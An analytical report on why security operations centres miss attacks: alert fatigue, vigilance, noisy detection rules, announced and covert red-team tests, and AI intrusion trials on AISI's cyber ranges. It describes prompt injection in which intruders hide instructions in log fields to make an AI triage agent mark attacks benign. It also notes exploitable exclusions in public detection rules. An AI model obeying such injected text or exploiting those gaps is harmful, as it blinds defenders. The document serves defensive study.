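When Alahmadi and colleagues asked what analysts meant by a false positive, most of the examples were benign triggers. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name matched "drop table", a database command that attackers use, and every sale set off an alarm. The SOC felt it couldn't turn the rule off. Another rule correctly reported outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly kept. The software wasn't malfunctioning in the usual sense in either case, which may be why 18 SOC staff in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a serious problem.

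A benign trigger can look exactly like an attack to an analyst who lacks local knowledge. One SOC investigated a flood of unfamiliar traffic before learning that the network team, who sat next to them, had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Elsewhere, an analyst raised the alarm over a customer's silent network on a Friday, having forgotten that the customer had a different working week. Analysts build up this knowledge over time. Exercise defenders have less of it but also need less, because a range has few unannounced projects or holidays.

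Analysts in routine work sometimes face pressure to pass alerts on rather than dismiss them. Alahmadi and colleagues also interviewed analysts at companies paid to monitor other organisations' networks. Some of these analysts passed on almost anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. The customer then has to decide which of the many warnings to act on.

### Alerts that nobody examines

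Analysts who face more alerts than they can check start to skip, delay or dismiss them, which is what practitioners call alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of it:

- the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision;
- the false positive rate, which here means the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious;
- the loss of decision quality, which is an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus the accuracy some hours later.

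By their definition, fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds a limit each SOC sets for itself. The uninvestigated rate corresponds closely to the second link in the detection chain.

The Illinois figures illustrate the pressure on that link. After automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained. Nine people on 40-hour weeks supply an average of 51 hours of work a day, so even if they had only read alerts, they would have had about 13 seconds for each. That is too little time to investigate a sign-in properly, so a team in this position has to deal with most alerts in bulk or leave them alone.

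All three measures can look good in a SOC that misses attacks. An analyst who selects 500 alerts and closes them together has technically made a decision on each one, so the uninvestigated rate is zero. When one alert in 10,000 is real, an analyst who dismisses them all has an accuracy of 99.99%. To measure fatigue usefully, a SOC would need to know how often its analysts examine and recognise alerts from attacks. It would have to plant some of these alerts because real ones are too rare.

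Analysts skip alerts selectively. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they cope by skimming for high severity, trusting the tool's score and silencing whole groups of alerts. A medium-severity alert about a stolen password, like the one in this report's opening example, can easily be missed as a result. Managers can make this worse by judging analysts on how many cases they close. Some analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had also lost respect for products that raised alarms without showing the reason, and one said such alarms led to no action at all.

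Even an alert that somebody examines can meet this scepticism when it is passed on. In the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, a new $1.6 million detection product flagged the attackers' malware. A SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Security staff had also switched off the product's ability to delete malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is a common precaution, because SOCs that see many false alarms don't trust software to interrupt the business.

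It is less clear whether frequent false alarms also make people worse at judging the alerts they do examine. Layman and Roden tested this with Cry Wolf, a simulated alert console, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023). Half of the alarms were false for one group of participants, and 86% were false for the other. The 86% group's median precision (the share of alarms they called real that were real) was 47% lower, and their median time on task was 40% longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they identified.

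The fall in precision is about what the higher share of false alarms would produce even if participants' judgement were unchanged. If participants in both groups recognised 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepted 20% of false alarms, their precision would be 80% when half the alarms were false and 39% when 86% were. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms slow people down than that they make people worse at recognising attacks. Lost time still lowers detection if it leaves other alerts unread. Months of work in a SOC where thousands of alerts in a row are harmless may also wear people down in ways that a single session with 86% false alarms cannot.

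### Silencing noisy rules

A SOC can also shorten its alert queue by changing its detection rules, because the way some are written creates unnecessary alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network monitoring rules, found that analysts had significantly more unnecessary work from rules that did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, raised a new alert for every repetition, or looked for a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which rule writers use in the hope of catching more attacks. The study's design principles reduced the workload at one SOC while maintaining coverage, but they involve a compromise between catching unfamiliar attacks and keeping the queue short.

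When a rule already in use is noisy, the team can ask another department to stop the harmless activity that triggers it, but usually has no authority to insist. It can make the rule more precise if the logs contain anything that distinguishes the harmless activity from malicious activity. Lowering the severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule gives up the detection. So the team usually adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting on one program, account or folder. This takes a minute and ends the unwanted alerts.

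In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) tracked such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many commercial and free products draw on. Across 8,234 changes to the rules' logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique.

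One rule detects programs that load a Windows component for managing backup snapshots. Backup software loads it every day, but ransomware also does so just before encrypting a victim's files. By April 2026 the rule had gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 were still in force and the other three had only been respelled. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the main Windows program folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exclusion with the names of the specific programs they run, but it was still unchanged three and a half years later.

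Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises a bad alert, and an excluded activity raises no alerts. Most withdrawals came within a year, which is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it directly. Its method was also imperfect. One author checked by hand 58 changes that the software had counted as new exclusions and confirmed 48.

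How much the exclusions weaken detection depends on whether an attacker can exploit them. An ordinary program with no special privileges could match about 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing the right filename. Another 33% required an attacker to first gain write access to a protected folder. Anyone, including an AI agent preparing an attack, can read these public rules. The study covered no real attacks, so it doesn't show whether anyone has used the gaps.

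SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations, whereas a SOC adjusts rules to its own network, and outsiders usually don't see the result. A cyber-range trial that uses the public rules will include their exclusions, but not the ones a real team has added over the years for its own backup software and scanners. Exclusions affect the first link of the detection chain, so greater vigilance can't compensate for them unless someone looks for intrusions without waiting for an alert.

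Combining alerts can also discard details that analysts need. The monitoring tool in Illinois merged repeated scanning alerts from one address into a single summary. This shortened the queue but dropped the list of machines the attacker had scanned. Only about half of the alerts from the second period still identified the target. Yang and colleagues had to recover the rest from connection logs, which the SOC keeps for just two years. An analyst who wants to know whether one strange scan reached an important server has to search those logs too.

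### Attention over a shift

Analysts also have to keep paying attention for hours. Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Research on it began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who were trained and motivated but started to miss signs of enemy submarines after about half an hour at the screen. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes how Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in 0.3-inch steps, one every second. Occasionally it took two steps at once, and observers pressed a button when they saw this. The test lasted two hours, and correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes.

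Researchers have found the same decline in many other tasks, usually within 15 minutes. McIntire and colleagues, working with the US Air Force, looked for it in a simulated cyber defence task. Twenty military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute trials. They had to memorise three suspicious combinations of internet address and port number and press a button whenever one appeared on the screen. At the same time, they had to watch a graph of network traffic and report whenever it crossed a red line. Their performance declined over time, and the decline correlated with changes in blinking, pupil size and how long their eyes stayed closed.

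A newer experiment complicates this result. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) introduced the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task, which spreads a simulated console over three monitors and requires some security knowledge. For example, participants have to rank threats by severity and pass on warnings about files that an intruder may have opened. The researchers kept mental load, the speed of new information and the faintness of the signals at their most difficult settings in static trials, and raised all three from their easiest settings to their hardest in dynamic trials. Performance improved over time in the static trials and declined in the dynamic ones.

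The improvement in static trials suggests that practice can outweigh tiredness when a task is demanding but steady. The decline in dynamic trials is harder to interpret because the task became more difficult over time. Participants may have done worse at the end because they were tired, because the work was harder, or because changes in workload are themselves disruptive, as earlier research has found. Such disruption would matter to a SOC, where hundreds of alerts can arrive at once after a quiet hour. In early 2022, scanning for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, helped produce one of the largest peaks in the Illinois data.

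All of these trials were much shorter than a working day. In their review, Guidetti and colleagues cite a study which found that active-duty cyber defenders worked about 10.5 hours a day and 51 hours a week, with very few breaks, and that many had clinically significant stress and burnout. The review suggests that a 40-minute trial might even have been a welcome rest. It also points out that McIntire and colleagues' task used at most three of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense expects of network defenders.

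These differences could affect alertness in opposite directions. Ten hours of work should tire people more than 40 minutes, but analysts move between reading alerts, searching logs and talking to colleagues, and this variety may keep them more alert than pressing a button would. They also set much of their own pace and can come back to an alert later. The laboratory results make it plausible that detection declines during a shift, but they can't show by how much.

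Exercise defenders work long days too, so tiredness alone would not create a vigilance gap. Their advantage is that they are rarely bored, because something hostile happens every few minutes or hours, and the event ends before months of false alarms can affect them. If the laboratory figures apply here, time on watch also matters less than how rare and how rushed the signals are. Detection by Mackworth's observers fell 10% in half an hour, while in the Air Force experiment described earlier, rarity lowered detection by more than 20 percentage points at the faster speed.

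### Nights, weekends and other work

The Illinois SOC operates day and night, but it discovers attacks mostly during office hours. Among the 91 attacks for which Yang and colleagues had the hour of discovery, discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. The SOC found the most attacks on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. Attacks began fairly evenly across the week, and more began outside working hours than within them. The researchers' definition puts 14 of the 24 hours outside working hours, so this does not mean that attackers chose those times deliberately. The SOC found about two-thirds of attacks on the day they began.

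The pattern may overstate today's delays, because these reports go back to 2002 and the SOC was much weaker before a major upgrade in 2010 and 2011. Still, the 2021 database attack fits the pattern well, since it began before 4 a.m. and an analyst noticed it just after 7 a.m. The simplest explanation is that fewer people were on duty.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, with almost nothing left over for holidays and illness. Nine people provide an average of just over two analysts on duty. Yang and colleagues note that teams of two to ten are among the most common sizes, so many SOCs can't have more than one or two people watching overnight. Even large organisations can be thinly staffed for their alert load. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, the respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day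 worked in SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts.

The people on duty also have plenty of other work. About 65% of the successful attacks in Illinois needed two or more analysts to investigate. For the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates, the investigation lasted 53 days on average, and the longest took 253 days. Each open case takes hours away from the queue, even though nobody works on it full-time. Analysts also adjust rules, document changes and review alarms with customers. One analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* had to break off the interview several times to deal with an incoming incident.

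Staff turnover probably harms a team's ability to recognise unusual activity more than its ability to fill shifts. A new analyst can take a place on the rota immediately, but doesn't yet know which servers run noisy backups or which customers close on Fridays. Burnout makes analysts more likely to leave. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite researchers who worked inside SOCs as analysts and described burnout as a cycle of human, technical and managerial problems that reinforce one another. An exercise team works together for three days, which is too short for turnover or burnout to develop.

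### What AI triage has changed

Much software now sorts alerts before people see them, which addresses several of these problems at once. The simplest approach, risk-based alerting, needs no AI, and many SOCs already use it. It adds up the suspicious signs for each machine or user and shows an analyst only the cases with a high total. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic test of it in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. One of their eight datasets came from a real company, where a single tool had raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

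One method scored each alert by combining its severity with how many other alerts had occurred nearby, how varied those were, how rare the alert was and whether it recurred at regular intervals. The score ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for chance. A team that starts with the highest-scoring alerts should find more attacks in the same time. But the method relies partly on attackers leaving several traces close together, so it should help least against one who moves slowly and sets off a single alert.

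Reported gains from machine-learning systems are even larger. DeepCASE, which Ndichu and colleagues review, groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once, and it reduced their workload by about 90%. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model identified all 592 known attacks with two false positives. This result covers only attacks that somebody had already labelled, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an intrusion that the company had missed.

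In Illinois, a 90% reduction would leave about 1,400 alerts a day and raise the time available for each from 13 seconds to more than two minutes. If the filter kept every alert caused by a real attack, it would also make attacks ten times as common in the queue. For the analyst in the earlier worked example, that would raise the best hit rate from 49% to about 77%, still short of the 93% in the exercise. The actual gain would be smaller, because a filter removes the most obviously harmless alerts first and leaves analysts the ones hardest to tell from attacks.

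Filtering out harmless alerts makes real attacks a larger share of what analysts see, but blocking attacks makes them rarer, which leads to the prevalence paradox that Sawyer and Hancock described. Many products do both, so the net effect on an analyst's alertness will differ from one SOC to another.

There is much less evidence from working SOCs than the number of products would suggest. Of the 87 main studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, only nine used real SOC data or a system in use. Members of the survey team co-wrote four of those nine, a conflict they disclose. Most of the others used public datasets, which often contain raw network traffic instead of alerts and have a far higher share of attacks than a real alert queue. The survey found only one study that tested its method in more than one environment.

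Large language models entered SOCs mainly as assistants. In a ten-month study at one organisation, 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries, of which 31%, the largest group, were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they saw and made the important decisions themselves. In Microsoft's trial of its Security Copilot with 149 novices, those who had the assistant were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate than those who did not. Handling each alert faster should reduce the number of alerts that nobody reads, but neither study measured how many attacks the analysts caught.

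Both studies used GPT-4, which is far less capable than the models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest range in December 2026. Ndichu and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the evidence did not yet support leaving critical decisions entirely to AI. That may already be too cautious about what current models can do, but it fairly describes what researchers had tested in working SOCs. Newer systems are agents rather than assistants, and they search logs, check an account's history and write up a case without waiting for instructions. Boredom doesn't affect their work on night shifts, and they can examine every alert if the organisation pays for the computing time.

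Using an AI agent for triage also gives an attacker a new way to interfere. The agent reads log entries, some of which contain text the intruder chose, such as a filename or account name. An intruder can hide instructions there that tell the agent to treat the activity as harmless, a technique called prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues consider it an urgent problem for SOCs that let language models act on alerts. They also warn that analysts may trust an AI system's verdict too readily when they can't see the reasons for it. An analyst who accepts a mistaken "benign" verdict will miss the attack.

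## What announced and unannounced tests by human attackers have found

The US government has published results from tests in which human red teams attacked networks with and without advance notice to the defenders. The military results come from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions. Congress has required it to assess the armed forces' network security every year since 2003, and most of its red teams attack during scheduled exercises. The cybersecurity agency CISA tests civilian organisations, sometimes without notice.

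### Red teams in military exercises

DOT&E's red teams mostly attack the networks that military staff use for their daily work, not a cyber range. The hosts are usually combatant commands, which direct US forces in one region or for one function, such as transport. During an exercise of a week or two, the red team works with the mock enemy, which may use documents the red team steals. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit, analyses these tests for DOT&E. Its *Challenges in Cyberspace* describes how IDA combines the red team's log of its actions with observers' notes on the defenders. The record of each attack ends when the red team reaches its goal or the defenders stop it.

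Defenders in exercises often failed to notice attacks that they had good reason to expect. By 2021 a red team took part in every exercise that DOT&E joined, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*. DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability*, which covers 20 assessments in the 2012 fiscal year, found that detection rates for break-ins remained low and that defenders had minimal ability to notice what the red teams then did with the information they reached.

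DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* describes a 2014 exercise, Turbo Challenge, in which the US Transportation Command quickly detected and stopped a red team of intermediate skill, one of the few times any command had done so. The command had strong passwords and well-protected public servers, and its defenders regularly reviewed network logs with automated scripts. In more than half of that year's assessments, local defenders detected some intrusions and responded, but many of the responses came too late to keep a capable attacker from moving to another machine or gaining more privileges.

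Later results are mixed. DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* still reported low detection rates. DOT&E's 2018 *Cybersecurity* report, which drew on exercises from 2014 to 2017, found that defenders had become better at detecting red teams but needed to process reported incidents faster and more accurately. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reported very few cases in which defenders detected an intrusion quickly and responded effectively. These findings are compatible because defenders can detect more attacks and still respond too slowly to stop them.

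The detection rates are classified, so outsiders can't compare them with results from cyber ranges or covert tests. The descriptions still set a rough limit on the gap between warned and unwarned defenders. If warned defenders catch 20% of attacks, unwarned ones can't do more than 20 percentage points worse. The relative drop could still be large, since falling from 20% to 5% means catching a quarter as many attacks. But most attacks in a test like this would succeed with or without a warning.

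Exercises also gave people a new reason to dismiss signs of an attack. In 2012 participants sometimes mistook the effects of more aggressive attacks for maintenance faults, poor system performance or artificial features of the exercise. They then ignored the events or failed to report them, which deprived the network defenders of information. Participants also found the procedure for confirming whether the red team had caused a problem slow and cumbersome, and in several cases they skipped it. A red team's presence may therefore make the people assigned to look for it more alert without much affecting everyone else.

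People outside the security team can be important in detecting attacks. In one 2015 exercise, an operator noticed an odd change on a display of the military situation, corrected it and told the network defenders, who stopped the attack. An exercise with only security analysts would leave out this means of detection.

### Help and handicaps in exercises

Some defenders knew more than the date of the test. Vikram Kulkarni and Shawn Whetstone, who wrote the IDA article on detection, note that defenders may know the red team's internet addresses in advance, which skews detection rates. A defender with that list can find the attack by searching the logs for those addresses, without recognising any suspicious activity. This is a much larger advantage than being alert, and a real intruder would not provide it.

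Preparation can also improve the tools. Before an exercise, DOT&E sometimes holds events where defenders adjust their sensors and practise responding. These improvements are real, and some may last after the exercise, but they mean that the network's alerts during the exercise may differ from those a few months earlier. Advance notice can therefore raise the chance of an alert as well as the chance that somebody examines and recognises it.

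Specialist Cyber Protection Teams reinforced some commands. In 2015, with support from one of these teams, a local team that hunted for intruders found the red team by reviewing logs. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* report for 2016 describes several similar successes, but adds that many Cyber Protection Teams arrived slowly and could offer little help. Some lacked suitable training or equipment. Early results from a 2015 comparison showed that teams that had trained together performed significantly better than teams that had not.

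Other exercises left out defenders who would normally be there. The Pentagon divides network defence into local teams, regional or service-wide providers, and a department-wide tier. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*, covering fiscal year 2013, found that most assessments included only the lower tiers, although the higher tiers by then did most of the important defensive work. In 2014 the regional providers joined half of the assessed exercises. A low detection rate from an exercise without them could make routine defence look worse than it was.

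The defenders were also not always hand-picked. In 2013, exercises run by the individual armed services relied heavily on people with beginner-level skills, while combatant commands had a more even mix of skill levels. The team in an announced exercise can therefore be weaker than an ordinary shift in a good commercial SOC.

Exercise organisers also restricted the attackers. They had other training goals and feared that a disruptive cyberattack would spoil them, so they usually limited red teams to gaining access and stealing information. Whetstone argues in *Information Assurance Assessments for Fielded Systems During Combatant Command Exercises* that such rules hide the effects of cyberattacks. In 2012 only a quarter of red-team activity directly disrupted the networks. Defenders often discover an intruder through the damage, so a red team allowed only to copy files gives them less to notice.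 However, a red team that has to finish in a week may have to work faster and more conspicuously than a spy would.

### How the attacker's methods change the score

Kulkarni and Whetstone developed a way to distinguish changes in the defenders from changes in the attacks. They describe each attack with two numbers: x, the share of the attacker's accesses that did not use valid credentials, such as a password, and y, the share of actions that used foreign tools, which are software the network's owner had not authorised. In one example, the attacker made two of five accesses without valid credentials and took three of ten actions with foreign tools, so x = 40% and y = 30%.

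Attacks with low values of x and y should be harder to detect, because an attacker who signs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary Windows tools looks much like an employee. The researchers tested this on exercises from 2014 to 2016 with a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the defenders detected the attack. Detection was least likely when both shares were low and most likely when both were high.

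The overall chance of detection also depends on how often an attacker uses each combination of methods, written p(x, y):

P(detected) = ∬ P(detected | x, y) p(x, y) dx dy

Assuming that every combination was equally likely, Kulkarni and Whetstone calculated that the overall chance of detection rose over the three years. Defenders had therefore become better at catching a fixed mixture of attacks, but the red teams remained successful by shifting towards the methods that defenders were least likely to detect.

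Defenders' overall detection rate can fall even as they improve, if the red team shifts to quieter attacks. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose defenders catch 20% of quiet attacks and 70% of noisy ones, and 30% of a red team's attacks are quiet. The defenders catch 55% overall. The next year they catch 30% of quiet attacks and 80% of noisy ones, but the red team makes 80% of its attacks quiet, so they catch only 40% overall.

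Comparing a warned team with an unwarned one carries the same risk. If a noisy red team attacks the first and a quiet one attacks the second, their scores will differ even if the warning had no effect. The regression could help correct for this, but it contains no measure of advance notice, and two numbers can't fully describe an attack. Kulkarni and Whetstone acknowledge that other factors also affected detection, including tips from intelligence reports and prior knowledge of the red team's addresses.

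### Red teams that stay all year

By 2013 DOT&E and US Pacific Command had concluded that testing once a year was not enough. They began developing a programme of smaller events throughout the year, with red teams that could keep working between exercises. In 2014 the leaders of Pacific Command, Strategic Command and Cyber Command approved standing rules for what DOT&E first called a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force and later Persistent Cyber Operations.

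One reason for the change was realism. A state's hackers can spend months studying a network, while an exercise red team has to find a way in, explore and reach its target within days. With more time, a red team can probe slowly, wait for an opportunity and use whatever access it already has. The other reason was that every exercise had needed separate permissions for each network and red team, which delayed tests and took up the time of people already in short supply.

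In fiscal year 2015, a persistent team working outside any formal test or exercise found an important vulnerability in networks that supported Pacific Command. The team gave the details to the people responsible, helped them find a solution and later checked that it was gone. By 2016, DOT&E reported that the longer operations of persistent teams had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of shorter, less realistic exercises had missed.

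Persistent teams also kept working when exercises stopped. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* describes how they worked remotely for six combatant commands during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the Pentagon quickly introduced a system for working from home, the teams found configuration errors that would have let an attacker into the commands' unclassified networks. An annual exercise would have found these errors only if it had taken place at the right time.

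These results are more about weaknesses in networks than about the people monitoring them. A persistent red team that finds a vulnerability has not shown that an analyst would fail to notice someone exploiting it. DOT&E did report in 2016 that red teams imitating attackers of moderate skill or less routinely got into military networks and operated undetected for extended periods. But it did not distinguish exercises from persistent operations, so the finding does not show whether defenders were less alert between exercises.

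Persistent operations are only partly covert. Commanders agree to them in advance, and the red teams regularly report to network managers and help fix what they find. Defenders who have been through this process probably know that a red team could be present at any time, but can't know which alert, if any, comes from it. This is closer to routine conditions than a two-week exercise is, although defenders at an ordinary company would not have the same constant reminder that they might be under test.

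The Pentagon has also not always been able to make these operations as persistent as their name implies. In 2021 a shortage of planners and operators made the activity at six commands more "part-time" than persistent, according to DOT&E. Its assessment that year also listed too little time on the network as one of the most common ways red teams differed from the most advanced real attackers. Even the longer operations may therefore understate what a patient state attacker could do.

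In 2013, DOT&E carried out three other assessments outside exercises, at the European, Africa and Central Commands, partly because budget cuts had cancelled exercises. The assessments were meant to develop ways to examine security under normal operating conditions and were not designed to compare the same defenders with and without a warning.

### CISA's tests of civilian organisations

The clearest unannounced test took place at a US federal agency that CISA has not named, where CISA began a SILENTSHIELD assessment in early 2023. According to CISA (2024), the red team in such an assessment first carries out a long simulation of a state-backed intrusion without notice, measuring how long such an attacker could remain inside, and then works directly with the organisation.

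Nobody at a federal civilian agency noticed a CISA red team for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Livesay (2024), in *CISA details security flaws exposed at civilian agency through ‘red team’ testing*, reports that the team had access to the network for eight months. The eight months may include the team's later work with the defenders, so they should not all count as time without detection.

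Poor logging helps to explain the failure. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency*, the agency did not collect logs properly and relied on a "known-bad" approach, which looks for activity already identified as malicious. This approach easily misses an attacker who uses new software or an employee's account. The network also had too few internal barriers to confine an intruder to one part of it.

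A warning would probably have helped this agency less than the length of the intrusion suggests. If staff had known that a red team was inside, they might have searched for unusual behaviour instead of waiting for an alert, but they would still have lacked some of the logs they needed. Weak tools and an unsuspecting team both contributed to the intrusion lasting five months, and it is impossible to tell from the result how much each contributed.

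Organisations can also request a red team assessment from CISA. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes one that an operator of critical infrastructure requested to find out how well it could detect and respond to an attack. Managers can request a test without telling the SOC. But somebody in the organisation still knows that a test is coming and has judged that detection deserves attention, so its security could be better or worse than average.

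The infrastructure operator's defenders found part of the intrusion. Divya, a journalist at GBHackers, reports that they discovered the red team's hidden programs on Linux machines by hunting for threats and studying NetFlow, a record of which machines exchange data. Some security products also blocked the first malicious files sent by email, but the red team still got past the EDR software and moved across the networks. Like the military hunters in 2015, the defenders found signs that automatic protection had missed.

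Differences between organisations can affect a test's result more than a warning does. In CISA's test of two organisations, described in the first section, one responded within minutes and the other never responded. If only the faster one had been warned, the result would have looked like overwhelming evidence that warnings make defenders more vigilant.

### What dwell time leaves out

Tests have an important advantage over real intrusions because the red team knows when it got in and can report a failure to detect it if nobody notices. A company that investigates real intrusions can measure dwell time only after somebody discovers the intruder, so its figures omit successful attacks that remain hidden.

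This can make a published median look much better than the typical intrusion. Suppose intruders get into 100 networks, and the victims eventually discover 60 of the intrusions. If they find half of those 60 within ten days, the published median dwell time is ten days, but by then they have found only 30 of the 100 intrusions. The median for all 100 is the time it takes to find the 50th, which may be months. If victims had found fewer than half of the intrusions, the median for all 100 could not be calculated, however short the published figure was.

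Short dwell times don't always result from good monitoring either. An attacker who encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom reveals the intrusion on purpose, perhaps only days after getting in. If more criminals do this sooner, the median dwell time falls without the defenders improving. An intruder who wants to steal documents for years has reason to stay hidden, and the SolarWinds attackers did so for months. According to DOT&E, they used new techniques to enter commercial networks and erased signs of their presence.

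How an intrusion is discovered matters for the same reason. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, the owners of stolen accounts reported two of the attacks. Those two have a dwell time like the others, even though the SOC's monitoring did not find them. Counting them as detections would credit the analysts on shift with discoveries they did not make, but it would be just as misleading to leave out attacks that the analysts missed.

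Covert tests have a milder form of the problem. If a test ends after five months with the red team still unnoticed, the dwell time is at least five months. Counting it as exactly five months in an average would make the defenders look better than they were. Reports on these tests should therefore include how many red teams were still unnoticed at the end, as well as how quickly defenders found the others.

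### Whether the warning caused the difference

Comparing a quick detection in an exercise with the five months at the federal agency does not isolate the effect of heightened vigilance, because the tests differ in too many other ways.

| | Military exercises | Persistent operations | SILENTSHIELD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Military commands, sometimes reinforced and sometimes without their higher tiers | Military commands | One civilian agency |
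| Notice | A scheduled exercise | Commanders permit attacks all year | None |
| Length | One or two weeks | Longer, though part-time in 2021 | Five months before anyone noticed |
| Attackers' aim | Information that could help the mock enemy | Weaknesses for the command to fix | Imitating a state-backed intrusion |
| Main result | Low but improving detection, with few fast and effective responses | Serious weaknesses that exercises had missed | A long intrusion that nobody noticed |

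None of these programmes tested comparable defenders against the same attack with and without a warning. Pacific Command comes closest to a fair comparison because it took part in both exercises and persistent operations. But the persistent teams had more time and freedom, so they could have succeeded through patience even if the defenders were equally alert all year. DOT&E also published the weaknesses those teams found, but not detection rates for each setting.

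Repeated exercises also train the defenders. DOT&E found that commands that regularly trained under cyberattack could better sustain their missions and suffered fewer losses. A command may do well in its fifth exercise because of what it learned in the first four, and it may keep some of that skill between exercises. Anyone who simply compared such a command with an organisation that has never faced a red team would wrongly attribute all of the benefit to expecting an attack.

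The evidence is stronger on what warned and unwarned defenders have in common. Military red teams used stolen passwords and the network's own tools to get past defenders who had reason to expect them, and the federal agency's search for known malicious activity was poorly suited to detecting the same methods. Knowing the date of an attack does little to help defenders who can't tell the attacker from an administrator. Where hunters had useful records and the skill to read them, they found intruders that automatic tools had missed. A warning is most likely to matter in networks like these, because defenders who have a reason to look can find the evidence.

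## AI intrusion trials and what their defenders knew

AI attackers have had their most striking successes on networks that nobody was defending, so advance notice could not have helped. For the hardest of these tests, Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the research systems in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

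### Ranges without a security team

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy's network as having separate Windows account systems for the company's corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network contained no intentionally planted way in. The model began on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems, and had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password.

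Endpoint protection ran on the range and could block actions or raise alerts, but AISI provided no SOC, so nobody would have read an alert, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. According to Thesis9's summary of AISI's caveats, the test therefore can't establish whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

AISI also gave the models only the objective, with no instruction to avoid detection. Both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, running experiments and building their own tools. Such experiments usually fail several times before one works, and the failures tend to leave rejected sign-ins and malformed requests in the logs, so a SOC might have had plenty to notice. But a criminal or a spy would probably tell the model to avoid detection, and the test does not show how much slower or less reliable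 it would then have been.

A security team would have had some time to react. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Even that is longer than the three and a half hours that passed before the Illinois analyst spotted the noisy database break-in. But these are the times taken to reach the final goal, and an intruder can do harm long before then.

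A router error in the set-up let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. On a correctly configured network, those break-ins would have given defenders more chances to catch the models. In the next version, AISI plans to separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

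If AISI simply added an analyst to this range, the detection rate would still be a poor estimate of the rate under routine conditions. The network had no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. Almost any strange sign-in would have come from the model, so an analyst could have reported every one and nearly always been right.

AISI has known about the missing defenders since at least February 2025, when Ghanem listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of the older capture-the-flag tests and described adding defensive tools to AISI's own ranges. The Last Ones, the small company network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, included a planted route, and AISI described it as "weakly defended". Zero Energy had much stronger automated controls, but still no team of defenders.

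### Staff who knew about the test

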